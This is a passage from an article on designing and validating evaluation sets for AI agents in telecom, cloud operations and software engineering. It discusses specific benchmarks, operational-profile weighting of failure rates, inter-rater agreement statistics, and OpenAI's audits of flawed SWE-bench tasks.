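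| Cloud-OpsBench | Tool outputs from a running test cluster | The faults and the customer traffic | Investigate with 12 tools, but not repair anything |
| CloudIR-Bench | Incidents, with causes and fixes published by the companies | A summary written by GPT-4.1 | Read the title and summary, then write a cause and a fix |
| TeleLogs | Engineering parameters of a network | The drive tests and their faults | Read the data and choose one of eight causes |

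### Building sensors: BTS-AgentBench

Kim and Lee wrote a program that turns stored sensor readings into conversations between an agent and a simulated building operator. It produced 532 conversations, with 356 for training, 87 for development and 89 for testing. All the test conversations come from a site that does not appear in the training or development sets.

One episode starts with a single reading. At 07:03:23.64 UTC on February 3, 2022, an air-pressure sensor in Zone 005 recorded a value of 12.9457. (The source gives no unit.) The episode then goes as follows:

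1. The operator asks for the reading but does not give a time, so the agent should ask for one.
2. The operator gives the exact time, and the agent looks up the value.
3. The operator then asks for the reading nearest to 07:03. The agent should find the same value and report that it is 23.64 seconds away, which is within the allowed limit of about 300 seconds.
4. The operator asks whether that week's data is good enough to use, then whether to report the reading.
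5. The operator asks which sensor the answer came from.

The program calculates each answer from the stored readings, so anyone with the archive can check that answer. Kim and Lee used the raw data to recalculate 261 results across the 89 test episodes and found no mismatches. They can also rebuild the released files exactly from the same inputs.

The agent chooses its own questions and tool calls, and its early mistakes can affect later steps. In one episode, the operator asked which sensor had the highest values in March, then changed the month to February. The agent found the sensor with the highest values in February but then checked the data quality of the March sensor. It still passed the check on its final answer. Kim and Lee looked at 81 runs with this kind of task and found the same type of mismatch in 28.

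They ran GPT, Gemini and Opus models on these episodes and on a second set built from district-heating data. Of 1,111 scored runs, 216 failed, including 123 that had passed the final-answer check. With that check alone, the pass rate would have been 91.6% instead of 80.6%.

Some of these failures would matter more to an operator than others. Using the wrong sensor is a serious error even if the final answer happens to be right, but leaving out a follow-up step may matter much less. Two reviewers read 31 failed runs, and both judged the answers they checked to be acceptable in 30 of them.

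BTS-AgentBench also includes some of the decisions that ZTE's success filter removes. The correct response can be to abstain when the data has too many gaps, or to ask for clarification when a time is too vague. The program uses fixed rules, not the judgment of an engineer on site, to determine when these responses are correct. It also excludes ties and close comparisons so that each question has a clear answer, which removes some of the harder decisions.

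The test covers only reading and reporting data. Kim and Lee do not intend it as a test of physical control, and they warn against treating its results as evidence of deployment safety.

### Injected faults: Cloud-OpsBench

Wang and colleagues built their test on Kubernetes, software that runs applications across a group of computers. They set up two demonstration applications, OnlineBoutique with 11 services and TrainTicket with 41, and simulated customer traffic. They introduced 57 types of fault, such as wrong settings, network delays and code bugs.

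Gemini 3 Pro wrote a plan for each fault. Other agents carried out the plan and checked that it caused the expected failure. The team then ran 12 diagnostic tools on the faulty system and saved the results, an average of 599 responses per case for OnlineBoutique and 1,708 for TrainTicket. When a new agent makes a query, it receives the saved response, or an error or empty result if the query is not covered.

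In a live system, the same injected fault can be mild in one run and severe in the next, which makes it hard to compare agents. With a saved snapshot, every agent investigates the same incident but can choose its own steps. But a snapshot is fixed, so the agent can't restart a service to see whether that helps, or wait a few minutes and look again.

The team also scored the evidence that agents collected. In one case, a service receives no traffic because Kubernetes is set to send traffic only to programs labeled "production", and the program behind the service lacks that label. Let *M*₁ be the finding that the service has no working destination, *M*₂ the labels that it requires, *M*₃ the labels that the program has, and *M*₄ a configuration file that contains both sets of labels. An investigation is complete if it satisfies

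*M*₁ ∧ [*M*₄ ∨ (*M*₂ ∧ *M*₃)].

The agent has to confirm the symptom and then either read the file or look up both sets of labels. This gives credit for different methods, unlike an answer key copied from one agent's steps.

GPT-5 identified both the faulty component and the type of fault in 68% of cases on both OnlineBoutique and TrainTicket. It was right with incomplete evidence in 33.1% of OnlineBoutique cases and 29.4% of TrainTicket cases, so nearly half of its correct answers lacked full support. To check whether the scoring was too strict, the team read 100 correct but incomplete investigations by GPT-5 and two other models. In 73, the agent stopped at a symptom without tracing its source. In another 22, the evidence was inconclusive and the agent guessed. Only five used a valid method that the team had not anticipated.

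In one case, a service's 90th-percentile response time rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4,004. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the code but never opened the code, which contained an instruction to pause for three seconds. The prompt's list of allowed fault types, which includes artificial delay, probably makes such guesses easier. An engineer diagnosing a real slowdown would not have such a list.

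Whole-run tests also measure the software around the model. Wang and colleagues ran GLM-5.1 with a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls and with Codex, a more elaborate agent program. On TrainTicket, accuracy was 55% with the simple loop and 67% with Codex, and the share of investigations with complete evidence rose from 38% to 81%. An operator would therefore need to test the model together with the software it plans to use.

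Cloud-OpsBench rejected 46 of 800 fault plans because they did not produce stable symptoms that an agent could diagnose. Sometimes Kubernetes worked around the fault, for example by moving a program to another computer. Each of the 754 remaining cases has one confirmed fault, so the agent never has to conclude that nothing needs fixing or separate two faults that occur together. Wang and colleagues name simultaneous faults and real incidents as areas for further work.

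### Published incident reports: CloudIR-Bench

Tran and colleagues collected 950 incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. The reports describe failures that affected customers, with causes and fixes documented by the companies' engineers. The researchers removed sentences that revealed the answer, and GPT-4.1 condensed the rest into a summary. The tested models then had to write the cause and the fix based on that summary.

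The events are more realistic than those in Cloud-OpsBench, but the task is less realistic because the model can't look at logs, check recent changes or ask anyone a question. In one incident from April 2022, customers worldwide received their Gmail messages late, and Google's systems rejected some incoming mail. A change to the settings that manage traffic had caused the problem. An engineer could find this by looking at recent changes, but the symptoms described don't favor it over many other possible causes.

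The summaries can also contain information that nobody had when the incident was first reported. One, for example, gives the length of an outage as five and a half hours. The researchers wanted to leave such information out, but this is difficult when the source is a report written afterwards.

The researchers read 375 root-cause answers from three models and judged 99 of them (26.4%) correct. Only seven were precise. Another 16 answers named no cause because of insufficient evidence, and the researchers counted these as incorrect. That scoring makes sense if the goal is to match the report, but in practice an answer that admits the evidence is insufficient may be better than one that invents a cause.

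The automatic scores measure how similar an answer is to the published text, so they can hide errors. In one incident, customers could not attach files to support requests because of a change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic between servers. A model blamed "the backend service, API, or database" and still scored well, partly because it described the symptoms in words similar to those in the published text.

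Tran and colleagues screened out reports that gave too little information about a cause or a fix, so incidents that engineers never explained are mostly missing. The people who labeled the reports had not worked on the incidents. Tran and colleagues also can't rule out that the tested models had seen the public reports in training, though the low scores suggest that the models were not simply recalling them.

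### Simulated drive tests: TeleLogs

In a drive test, engineers drive through an area with a phone or other device and measure the network's performance. Sana and colleagues, most of whom work at Huawei, simulated such tests using the engineering parameters of a real network, such as the position, height and angle of its antennas.

Every item has the same symptom, a download speed below 600 megabits per second. The model receives the network settings and a table of measurements and must choose the most likely of eight causes. These include the car moving faster than 40 km/h, the serving cell covering a distance of more than 1 km, an antenna that tilts too far down, interference from neighbouring cells, and badly chosen settings for handing a device from one cell to the next.

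A simulation has the advantage that its designers know the cause of each fault, whereas engineers in the field may never be sure. But the model doesn't have to decide which measurements to collect, and it can identify some causes by checking a simple threshold against the table. The true cause is also always on the list, while a real slowdown could have several causes at once, or one that the designers did not include.

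TeleLogs therefore shows that leading models differ widely in how well they read simulated drive tests. Their scores may also reflect skill at finding faults in live networks, but an operator would need cases from its own network to check.

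## Choosing which operational records enter the set

An operator may have thousands of tickets and traces from its own network to test a model on, but a test built from them isn't necessarily representative. A fault that an engineer fixes without opening a ticket may leave no record. Designers then drop records they can't score, reproduce or share. The remaining records may be a convenience sample, a weakness that Bean and colleagues also found in published benchmarks.

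### The operational profile

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) sets out a way to plan development and testing around how people will use a system. An operational profile lists the situations that arise when a system is used, with the probability of each.

Musa's StickyMinds article *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* gives the example of a call-forwarding service, adapted from a project at AT&T. The team allocated 85 of its 500 test cases (17%) to fax calls. For these, testers chose with equal probability among groups of inputs that the software handles differently, such as forwarding to a local number. Musa says companies can usually get the probabilities for a profile from field data, an earlier release or the product's business case, and that a profile with some errors is still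 far better than none.

With a profile, a designer can calculate how often a system should fail in use:

expected failure rate = Σ *p*ᵢ*f*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of situation *i*, and *f*ᵢ is the share of cases in that situation where the system fails. Suppose an operator's faults fall into three groups:

| Situation | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
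| Routine alarm with a known fix | 80% | 2% | 1.6 points |
| Fault that involves several devices | 19% | 10% | 1.9 points |
| Fault during planned maintenance | 1% | 50% | 0.5 points |

In use, the model would fail in 4% of cases. On a test with equal numbers of items from each group, it would fail about 21% of the time. Both figures are correct, but only the 4% is the failure rate the operator would experience.

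The mix can also change which model looks better. Suppose a second model fails on 4% of routine alarms, 8% of faults with several devices and 20% of faults during maintenance. It would fail about 11% of the items on the equal test, roughly half as many as the first model. In use, it would fail in 4.9% of cases, slightly more often than the first model, because it is worse at the routine alarms that make up most of the work.

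*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models and concludes that reliability depends on the user as well as the model. If another operator's faults split 50%, 40% and 10% across the same groups, the first model, unchanged, would fail in 10% of cases there.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. At a failure rate of 4%, the chance of completing 20 tasks without a failure is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. This assumes that the tasks are independent and the model starts each one in a fresh session. They warn that the assumption does not hold for agents whose memory or tool use links one task to the next.

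An operator also has to estimate the profile, and a short log gives a poor estimate for rare situations. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) describes a method that sorts requests into groups of similar difficulty and counts how many in the log fall into each. The method uses a range of starting assumptions about usage instead of a single one. If *m* of *M* logged requests belong to a group, and the starting assumptions have a total weight of *s*, the group's estimated share lies between *m*/(*M* + *s*) and (*m* + *s*)/(*M* + *s*). For one request in a log of 100, with *s* = 2, the share is between 1.0% and 2.9%. In the example above, faults during maintenance could therefore add from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points to the failure rate.

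Not every test needs to match the profile. Zhao separates debug testing, which looks for failures so that developers can fix them, from acceptance testing, which estimates how often a system will fail in use. A good set for debugging contains many hard and unusual cases, but the number of faults it reveals is a poor measure of reliability. In a study of nine IBM software products that Zhao cites, about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of these would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

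### From developers' requests to Harvest

The software industry has the most detailed public accounts of how to select records. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, April 2026) describes a pipeline that researchers at Meta used to turn developers' sessions with an AI coding assistant into a test set called Harvest. Each item contains a request exactly as the developer typed it, the code change that Meta accepted as a result, and tests that fail without the change and pass with it. The model being tested is given only the request and the code without the change.

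The team started with sessions from one assistant and kept only those in which the developer sent a single message. The assistant records which AI-written code survives in the final change, so the team could link each request to its result. They then applied several filters.

| Filter | What it removes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation per change | Changes that came from more than one conversation | One request might not describe the whole change |
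| Leaked solutions | Requests that cite the finished change by its number | An agent could look up the answer |
| Testability | Requests for explanations, documentation or changes to appearance only | Tests can't score them |
| Templates | Automatic messages, such as requests to summarize a conversation | No developer wrote them |
| Reversal | Changes that the team can't cleanly undo in today's code | The model has to start from code without the change |
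| Test relevance | Tests with no connection to the changed code | Their failures say nothing about the task |
| Repeated runs | Tests that pass without the change, or fail because of the test system | They would give a false signal |

The reversal step is needed because Meta keeps its code in one huge repository, and the search services and build tools work only with recent versions. The team can't restore the code from the day of the request, so they undo the one change in the current code. Older changes are more likely to be impossible to undo because other developers have since edited the same files, so the set favors recent work.

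The last filter deals with flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. The team runs each test three times on the code without the change and counts only the third result, because early runs often fail while the system is still setting up. The team also discards any test whose log shows a known kind of temporary failure, such as a timeout.

The evaluation set contains 132 tasks drawn from tens of thousands of code changes. The median change is 39 lines long, and the most common language is Hack, which Meta developed and few public benchmarks cover. Many requests depend on knowledge that developers inside the company share. For example, one request is to fix a search filter that has stopped working by making it work the same way as another file.

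Jha and colleagues warn that the remaining tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than ordinary requests. The filters remove unclear requests, long debugging sessions and any work that did not lead to an accepted change. The last exclusion resembles TeleCom-Bench's success filter. If the assistant failed and the developer gave up or wrote the code by hand, the request never reaches Harvest. A company choosing a new model would want to know whether that model could do better on these requests.

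Even the order of the filters affects the mix of tasks. In an earlier version, the team ran the tests once before checking their relevance and got 108 tasks. Checking relevance first, with the same developer requests, produced 132 tasks and added some in Kotlin, Swift and TypeScript, but it kept only about 60% of the earlier version's tasks on removing unused code.

### How exact the Harvest scores are

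Jha and colleagues ran five models on the 132 tasks, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most, 58.2%, and the weakest model solved 42.9%. The standard error for a score of 58.2% on 132 tasks is about

√(0.582 × 0.418 / 132) ≈ 4.3 points,

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 67%. Running each model three times reduces the effect of luck within a task but adds no new tasks. The error bars in the paper show only the range across the three runs, so they understate the uncertainty about how a model would do on other requests of the same kind.

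The 15.3-point gap between the best and worst models is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error would be about 6 points if the models had attempted separate sets of tasks, and it is usually smaller when they all attempt the same tasks, as they did here. But the top three models are within about a point of each other, and Jha and colleagues advise against choosing between them on this evidence.

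These calculations treat the 132 tasks as a random sample of the work that passes the filters, so they cannot correct for the work that the filters remove. A set of 13,000 tasks chosen in the same way would have a standard error of less than half a point but the same gaps in coverage.

### Whether the automatic filters match human judgment

Two of the filters use Claude Sonnet 4.5. One judges from the request alone whether tests could score the task, and the other reads the code to decide whether a test is relevant. Two of the researchers checked samples of these decisions by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion.

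| Decision | Cases checked | Classifier agreed with the final human label | The two people agreed before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can tests score this request? | 100 | 87% | 85% |
| Is this test relevant to the change? | 50 | 86% | 70% |

Jha and colleagues conclude that the classifiers match or exceed human consistency, but the last two columns measure different things. One compares a classifier with a settled answer, and the other compares two people with each other. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them still matches the final answer. If discussion changed only the disputed labels, the average person matched the final label about 92.5% of the time on the first question and 85% on the second. By that measure, the classifier did somewhat worse than a person at judging requests and about as well at judging tests.

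The classifier also made more mistakes on the requests it rejected than on those it admitted. The reviewers judged that three of the 50 admitted requests were untestable and that ten of the 50 rejected requests should have been kept. Jha and colleagues prefer wrongful rejections because these shrink the set without adding bad tasks. But the sample contained equal numbers of admitted and rejected requests, and the full pool may not. If the classifier rejects three requests for every one it admits, these error rates imply that it discards about 39% of the testable requests.

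The discarded requests also follow a pattern. In five of the ten cases, the developer wanted a code change but worded the request like an investigation, for example by asking the agent to add some logs. Casual requests like these are part of what separates real use from public benchmarks, so discarding them works against the purpose of the set.

### Sessions with many messages

Harvest covers only requests that a developer made in one message. Data from JetBrains, which makes programming software, gives some idea of how much this leaves out. In October 2026, *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) analyzed 4,782 sessions between developers and a coding agent. The developer sent only one message in 50.9% of the sessions and at least three in a third of them.

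Single-message sessions make up half the sessions but only about 17% of the roughly 14,000 messages. If Meta's developers behave similarly, a set like Harvest could represent a typical session fairly well and still miss most of what developers ask for.

Slinko and colleagues also compared the sessions with SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks come from issues, the bug reports and feature requests that developers file for a software project. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of its tasks, compared with 44.8% of messages in the JetBrains data. Developers also asked the agent to explain code, plan a change, review work or run a command, and they often moved between these in one session.

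To capture this, the team describes use with three distributions, which cover session length, request type, and how often one type follows another. This is an operational profile with the order of events added. When they applied the same method to three public collections of coding sessions, the results differed for each. For example, requests to run something dominated one collection, while another was close to the JetBrains data but had more planning. A company that uses another product's profile may therefore test the wrong kinds of work.

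The labels are less certain than the counts. A language model assigned each message to one of 16 types, and three such models agreed with each other on 76.1% of labels on average. Slinko and colleagues had no human labels to measure accuracy against, though they checked samples by eye while writing the type definitions.

A more realistic format does not always change the score. One study split the description of each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three messages, so the agent learned the requirements gradually. This roughly doubled the cost of a run, but the share of tasks solved did not change consistently across models. However, the messages were set in advance, so nobody corrected the agent or changed their mind after seeing its work, as a real developer might.

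Slinko and colleagues recommend that designers state which people, product, sessions and time period an evaluation set is meant to represent. Otherwise, nobody can check whether it is representative.

### Putting scattered work back together

Another option is to keep the longer jobs and reconstruct them. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) does this with a system called SessionFarmer, using public records that combine developers' conversations with snapshots of the code. A snapshot lists every conversation open at the time, even those unrelated to the code, and one job can span several conversations.

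SessionFarmer first joins snapshots into a cluster if they share a conversation and were taken within 24 hours of each other. Next, a language model reads the conversations and keeps only those in which it can identify messages or edits that led to the code. It then divides each cluster into episodes with one goal each. This process reduced 5,851 sessions to 2,708 clusters, then 338 episodes and, after further checks, 242 tasks.

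About 87.6% of the tasks in this set and a smaller private one depend on something the developer said after the first message, and about 14% span more than one session. For 34 of these multi-session tasks, the team tested how much of the job a model could recover from part of the record. A task description written from the first message covered 26% of the requirements, one from the first session covered 54%, and one from the whole episode covered 75%. The checklist of requirements came from the whole episode, which favors the longest version, but the first message clearly leaves out many requirements.

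SessionFarmer keeps only episodes with between 100 and 5,000 lines of changed code, not counting tests, and removes work that needs private credentials or special hardware. More than half of Harvest's tasks would fall below the lower limit, since their median change is 39 lines. A team that mostly makes small fixes would find little of its work in a set with SessionFarmer's limits.

Harvest keeps the developer's own words but drops any change that took several conversations. SessionFarmer keeps those changes but has a language model rewrite the requirements as one complete description, with a median length of about 350 words. In the JetBrains data, a developer's first message averaged about 31 words. SessionFarmer's tasks therefore test whether an agent can do a well-described job more than whether it can work out what a developer wants.

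Lu and colleagues asked four engineers to check 28 tasks that SessionFarmer had built from records at the engineers' own company. The engineers accepted the episode boundaries in 94.6% of reviews. This is good evidence that the finished tasks correspond to real pieces of work, but the engineers did not review the episodes that the filters had removed.

### Selecting items because they separate models

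A designer who mainly wants to rank models has a reason to depart from the profile, because items that every model passes or every model fails do not help with a ranking. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system at Meta, designed to select items that separate models. An AI agent selects past code changes, runs models of known relative strength on them, and revises the selection until the stronger models score clearly higher.

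For one group of teams, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks first selected and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent then searched for larger changes, spanning three to six files and at least 50 lines. This search replaced 81 of the 96 tasks, and the scores fell to 67% and 59%.

The method seems to produce useful rankings. Across five groups of teams, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 60.6% on the finished sets at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort, although the agent had not compared these settings during selection. GPT-5.5 scored 65.8% and GPT-5.4 scored 60.5%. This second result is weaker evidence because GPT-5.5 graded the answers, both here and during selection, and may have favored its own. But a ranking on large changes does not show how much difference a team would notice. If these teams mostly make small changes, the original near-tie may be closer to their experience than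 the eight-point gap.

### Asking practitioners what to cover

Designers can also ask people in the industry which work matters, and then look for data. The GSMA did this for the second version of its telecom test suite, published in October 2025. Twelve mobile operators, including AT&T, Orange and Vodafone, submitted 34 use cases in eight areas, from forecasting to customer support. Most of their priorities concerned managing, configuring and troubleshooting networks.

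According to GSMA's *Addressing the AI Accuracy Gap*, operators submit their use cases and requirements, and a team of experts from across the industry builds tests for the ones it prioritizes. The GSMA combines and anonymizes the submissions. This probably makes operators more willing to take part, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test meets the need it was built for.

Two working groups then took on the three priority areas. One created TeleYAML, the 300-item network configuration test. The other adopted TeleLogs, the simulated drive tests described earlier. A team can therefore identify the right work this way and still end up with synthetic data, because naming a use case does not give the team records for it.

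The overall score can also fail to reflect the operators' priorities. Besides TeleLogs and TeleYAML, the suite has three sets, on telecom knowledge, standards documents and mathematics. GPT-5's overall score of 65.55 is the plain average of its five results, so these three sets carry 60% of the weight, although operators had mostly asked for help with running networks. GPT-5 scored 80.00 on TeleLogs but only 27.07 on TeleYAML, and its average on those two is 53.5, twelve points below its overall score.

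No set in the suite covers customer support or forecasting. That may be sensible for a first round, since operators gave these areas lower priority. But an operator planning to use a model for customer support can't take the overall score as evidence of how well the model will do that job.

### Coverage by frequency and by importance

Logs show how often each kind of work occurs, but practitioners can better judge which work matters. A set sampled only by frequency will contain few rare cases, including the severe failures that worry operators most. It will also miss work that people don't yet give to the system. For example, developers may have stopped asking an assistant for things it does badly, so those requests would be missing from the log even if a better model could handle them.

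A set based only on importance may leave out routine work, because engineers asked to name critical tasks may think of dramatic outages and forget an alarm they handle forty times a day. A model that is slightly worse on that alarm could cause more trouble in total than one that fails on a rare fault. The list also reflects the needs of the people who made it, and the 12 operators in the GSMA's exercise may have different needs from a small rural network. Without probabilities, nobody can turn the results into an expected failure rate.

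Selecting records by frequency of use is compatible with covering rare but serious cases. The National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) defines the population for a software test as all possible scenarios of use, including exceptional ones, each with its frequency. According to the StickyMinds article, Musa allocates test cases mainly by use but adjusts for critical operations. Slinko and colleagues suggest a main set that follows actual use, with separately reported tests for rare but serious requests, such as commands that delete data.

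A designer can also include more of the rare cases and correct for this afterwards. Zhao points out that testers may sample failure-prone situations more often than they occur, provided they then weight the results by the operational profile. Take the three groups of faults from the earlier example and a budget of 300 items:

| | Items in proportion to use | Equal numbers, then weighted |
|---|---|---|
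| Routine alarms | 240 | 100 |
| Faults with several devices | 57 | 100 |
| Faults during maintenance | 3 | 100 |
| Standard error of the overall failure rate | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Standard error for faults during maintenance | 29 points | 5 points |

Both designs give an expected failure rate of 4%. The equal split makes that figure slightly less precise, but it provides a usable estimate for faults during maintenance, where three items would give almost no information. To set the weights, the operator still needs a log or a defensible estimate of how often each situation occurs.

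Keeping the groups separate also helps when use changes. Wohlin notes in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing* that a reliability figure based on one pattern of use becomes a problem once new services or habits alter that pattern. If faults during maintenance rose from 1% to 5% of the work, and routine alarms fell to 76%, the operator could put the new weights into the formula and get an expected failure rate of 5.9% without running the model again. This works only if the faults within each group stay much the same. A new type of equipment could bring faults that the existing items don't cover, and the operator would need new items to measure the model's failure rate on them.

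## What domain experts do, and how far their review can be trusted

Experts can do four jobs in building an evaluation set: identifying the work it should test, writing items, checking items and grading answers. Some papers say only that experts "reviewed" the items, which could mean almost any of these. The jobs need different knowledge, and an expert who does one well may be poorly suited to another.

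### The four jobs

To name the work, designers need people who do it or manage it, such as the mobile operators who gave the GSMA their use cases, though these people mainly know the job as their own company does it. Designers can combine their opinions with the content validity ratio, which the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975. Each expert says whether a task is essential to the job. If *n* of *N* experts say yes,

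CVR = (*n* − *N*/2) / (*N*/2).

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the task essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. Suppose eight out of ten network engineers say it is essential for a test to cover "super cell" alarms. The ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if four out of five engineers said so, but that is weaker evidence, because five people tossing coins would score at least 0.6 about 19% of the time, and ten people about 5.5% of the time. The ratio applies only to tasks already on the list.

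Item writers need to know the work well enough to invent or adapt a case. For *KlinikeBench* (2026), clinicians wrote 333 encounters between an agent and a simulated patient. They chose a disease and its findings, then wrote the patient's persona and the requirements for handling the case, with a language model helping with wording and format. Afterward, they watched an agent interview the patient and fixed any problems, such as a patient who revealed too much or a requirement that no agent could meet. This step helps because the writers already know the diagnosis and may not otherwise notice that the patient never gives enough information to reach it.

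Experts can also write grading criteria for situations they did not supply. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, but language models generated most of the conversations. The criteria may be excellent, but the physicians' involvement doesn't show that the conversations resemble what patients ask. ClinConsensus instead uses cases that experts selected from medical practice in China.

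Reviewers see the question, the answer key and sometimes the source. They can tell whether the key is right and the wording is clear, but they find it harder to foresee every valid answer the key would reject, especially if they don't know the particular equipment or code.

Graders see a model's response, usually with an answer key or rubric. They can't see what would happen if someone acted on the response, such as whether a repair would last or a patient would recover, so for open-ended work they have to predict this from experience.

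### How to measure agreement

Designers often give the same items to several experts and report how often they agree. A simple percentage can be misleading, because experts who give most items the same label will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

*α* = 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the experts' actual disagreement, and *D*ₑ is the disagreement we would expect if all their labels were shuffled. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

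Suppose two engineers each label ten test items as sound or flawed. They both call seven items sound, they both call one flawed, and they disagree on two. They agree on 80% of the items, so *D*ₒ is 0.2. Of their 20 labels, 16 are "sound" and 4 are "flawed". The probability that two labels drawn at random will differ is

*D*ₑ = 2 × 16 × 4 / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.337,

which gives *α* = 1 − 0.2/0.337 ≈ 0.41. By a common rule of thumb, an alpha of at least 0.80 is good and anything below 0.67 is too low to rely on, so 80% agreement is well short of the mark here.

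Alpha can also be negative. If one expert rates all ten answers in a set 4 out of 5 and another rates them all 2, alpha is about −0.9. The experts have different standards, but they don't disagree about which answers are better, because neither ranks any answer above another.

Experts who largely agree can still be wrong, because people with the same gap in their knowledge can all make the same mistake. To find out how often a review misses flaws, someone has to check the items again, preferably with new evidence. Software engineering has the best record of such rechecks.

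### SWE-bench Verified: three reviewers per task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of coding tasks from 12 public Python projects. Each task gives an agent an issue and the project's code as it was before developers resolved the issue. The agent has to change the code so that it passes tests taken from the developers' solution. The agent does not see the tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company had 93 developers check SWE-bench tasks. Its engineers first labeled 50 tasks carefully and used them to screen reviewers. The developers knew Python but weren't necessarily experts in the 12 projects the tasks came from, though they had time to study the code.

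Three developers separately reviewed each of 1,699 tasks. They rated how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI kept the highest of the three ratings and discarded any task with a 2 or 3.

One example of a discarded type of problem comes from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. In the issue, someone reports that a function ignores an option called "copy" and asks whether this is intended. To pass, an agent has to add a warning that the option is obsolete, using the exact wording the developers chose in a later discussion. An agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of guessing that wording.

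The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear issues and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other problems. From the remaining 540 or so, it kept as many of the longer tasks as possible and drew the rest at random to make a set of 500, called SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original set. Agents also did better within each difficulty level, which is evidence that the review removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

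Keeping the harshest of the three developers' labels catches more flaws but also removes more good tasks. If each developer notices a certain flaw 60% of the time, and their misses are independent, all three will miss it only 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time. But if each wrongly flags 10% of the sound tasks, also independently, together they will discard about 27% of them (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted the loss of good tasks and called its filtering probably overzealous.

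### What the later audit found

Even so, many flawed tasks got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports on the 138 of the 500 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of all the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the issue description. The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

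In one task, an agent has to resolve an issue by making pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code, read type hints. The tests import get_annotation, a function the developers wrote as part of their own solution. The issue doesn't mention this function, so an agent that solves the problem another way fails before any test runs. The task had passed three reviews, even though the import is easy to see in the test file.

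In another case, the developers had fixed three bugs in a mathematical function at once. The issue describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed that one and failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a strong model kept failing them. Tests that reject correct solutions are a common reason for such failures, so flawed tasks were bound to be overrepresented. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, which is a minimum because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Those tasks can't have tests that reject every solution, because o3 solved them consistently, but some may have tests that are too easy to pass.

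Even a rate of 16.4% matters, because a model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, close to the best published score at the time, 80.9%. Comparisons between leading models therefore depended heavily on their results on flawed tasks, some of which they may have passed because they had seen the solutions in training.

The two rounds of review also started from different evidence. The developers in 2024 had to imagine which valid solutions the tests might reject, whereas the engineers in 2026 looked at tasks where something had already gone wrong. An operator could use the 2026 approach on a telecom set. If a strong model keeps failing an item, an engineer should check the answer key before concluding that the model lacks the skill.

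### SWE-Bench Pro: engineers and AI checkers

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer tasks. It later withdrew that advice after a similar audit, which it describes in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit found four main kinds of flaw in the 731 public tasks:

| Flaw | What is wrong | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
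| Overly strict tests | They require details of the code that the prompt doesn't specify | Correct solutions fail |
| Underspecified prompt | It leaves out requirements that the tests enforce and a developer couldn't reasonably infer | Sensible solutions fail |
| Low-coverage tests | They check too little of the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
| Misleading prompt | It contradicts the tests or suggests the wrong behaviour | Models that follow the prompt fail |

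An automatic filter examined the prompts, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. AI agents that could read the code and run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the full set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the full set.

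OpenAI concludes that about 30% of the tasks are broken and that its agents flagged tasks more cautiously than the engineers did. The agents were especially likely to overlook weak tests, naming them as the main problem in 4.1% of the set, compared with 9.4% for the engineers. But nobody knows the true number, and the engineers may have flagged too much, because they knew the tasks were suspect and could read the agents' analysis after forming a first opinion.

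The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. OpenAI could have mixed some of these into their review without telling them, to estimate how many flawed tasks the filter missed and how readily the engineers flagged good ones. For example, if the engineers had found flaws in 5 of 100 tasks drawn at random from the 445, that would suggest about 22 flawed tasks in the whole group.

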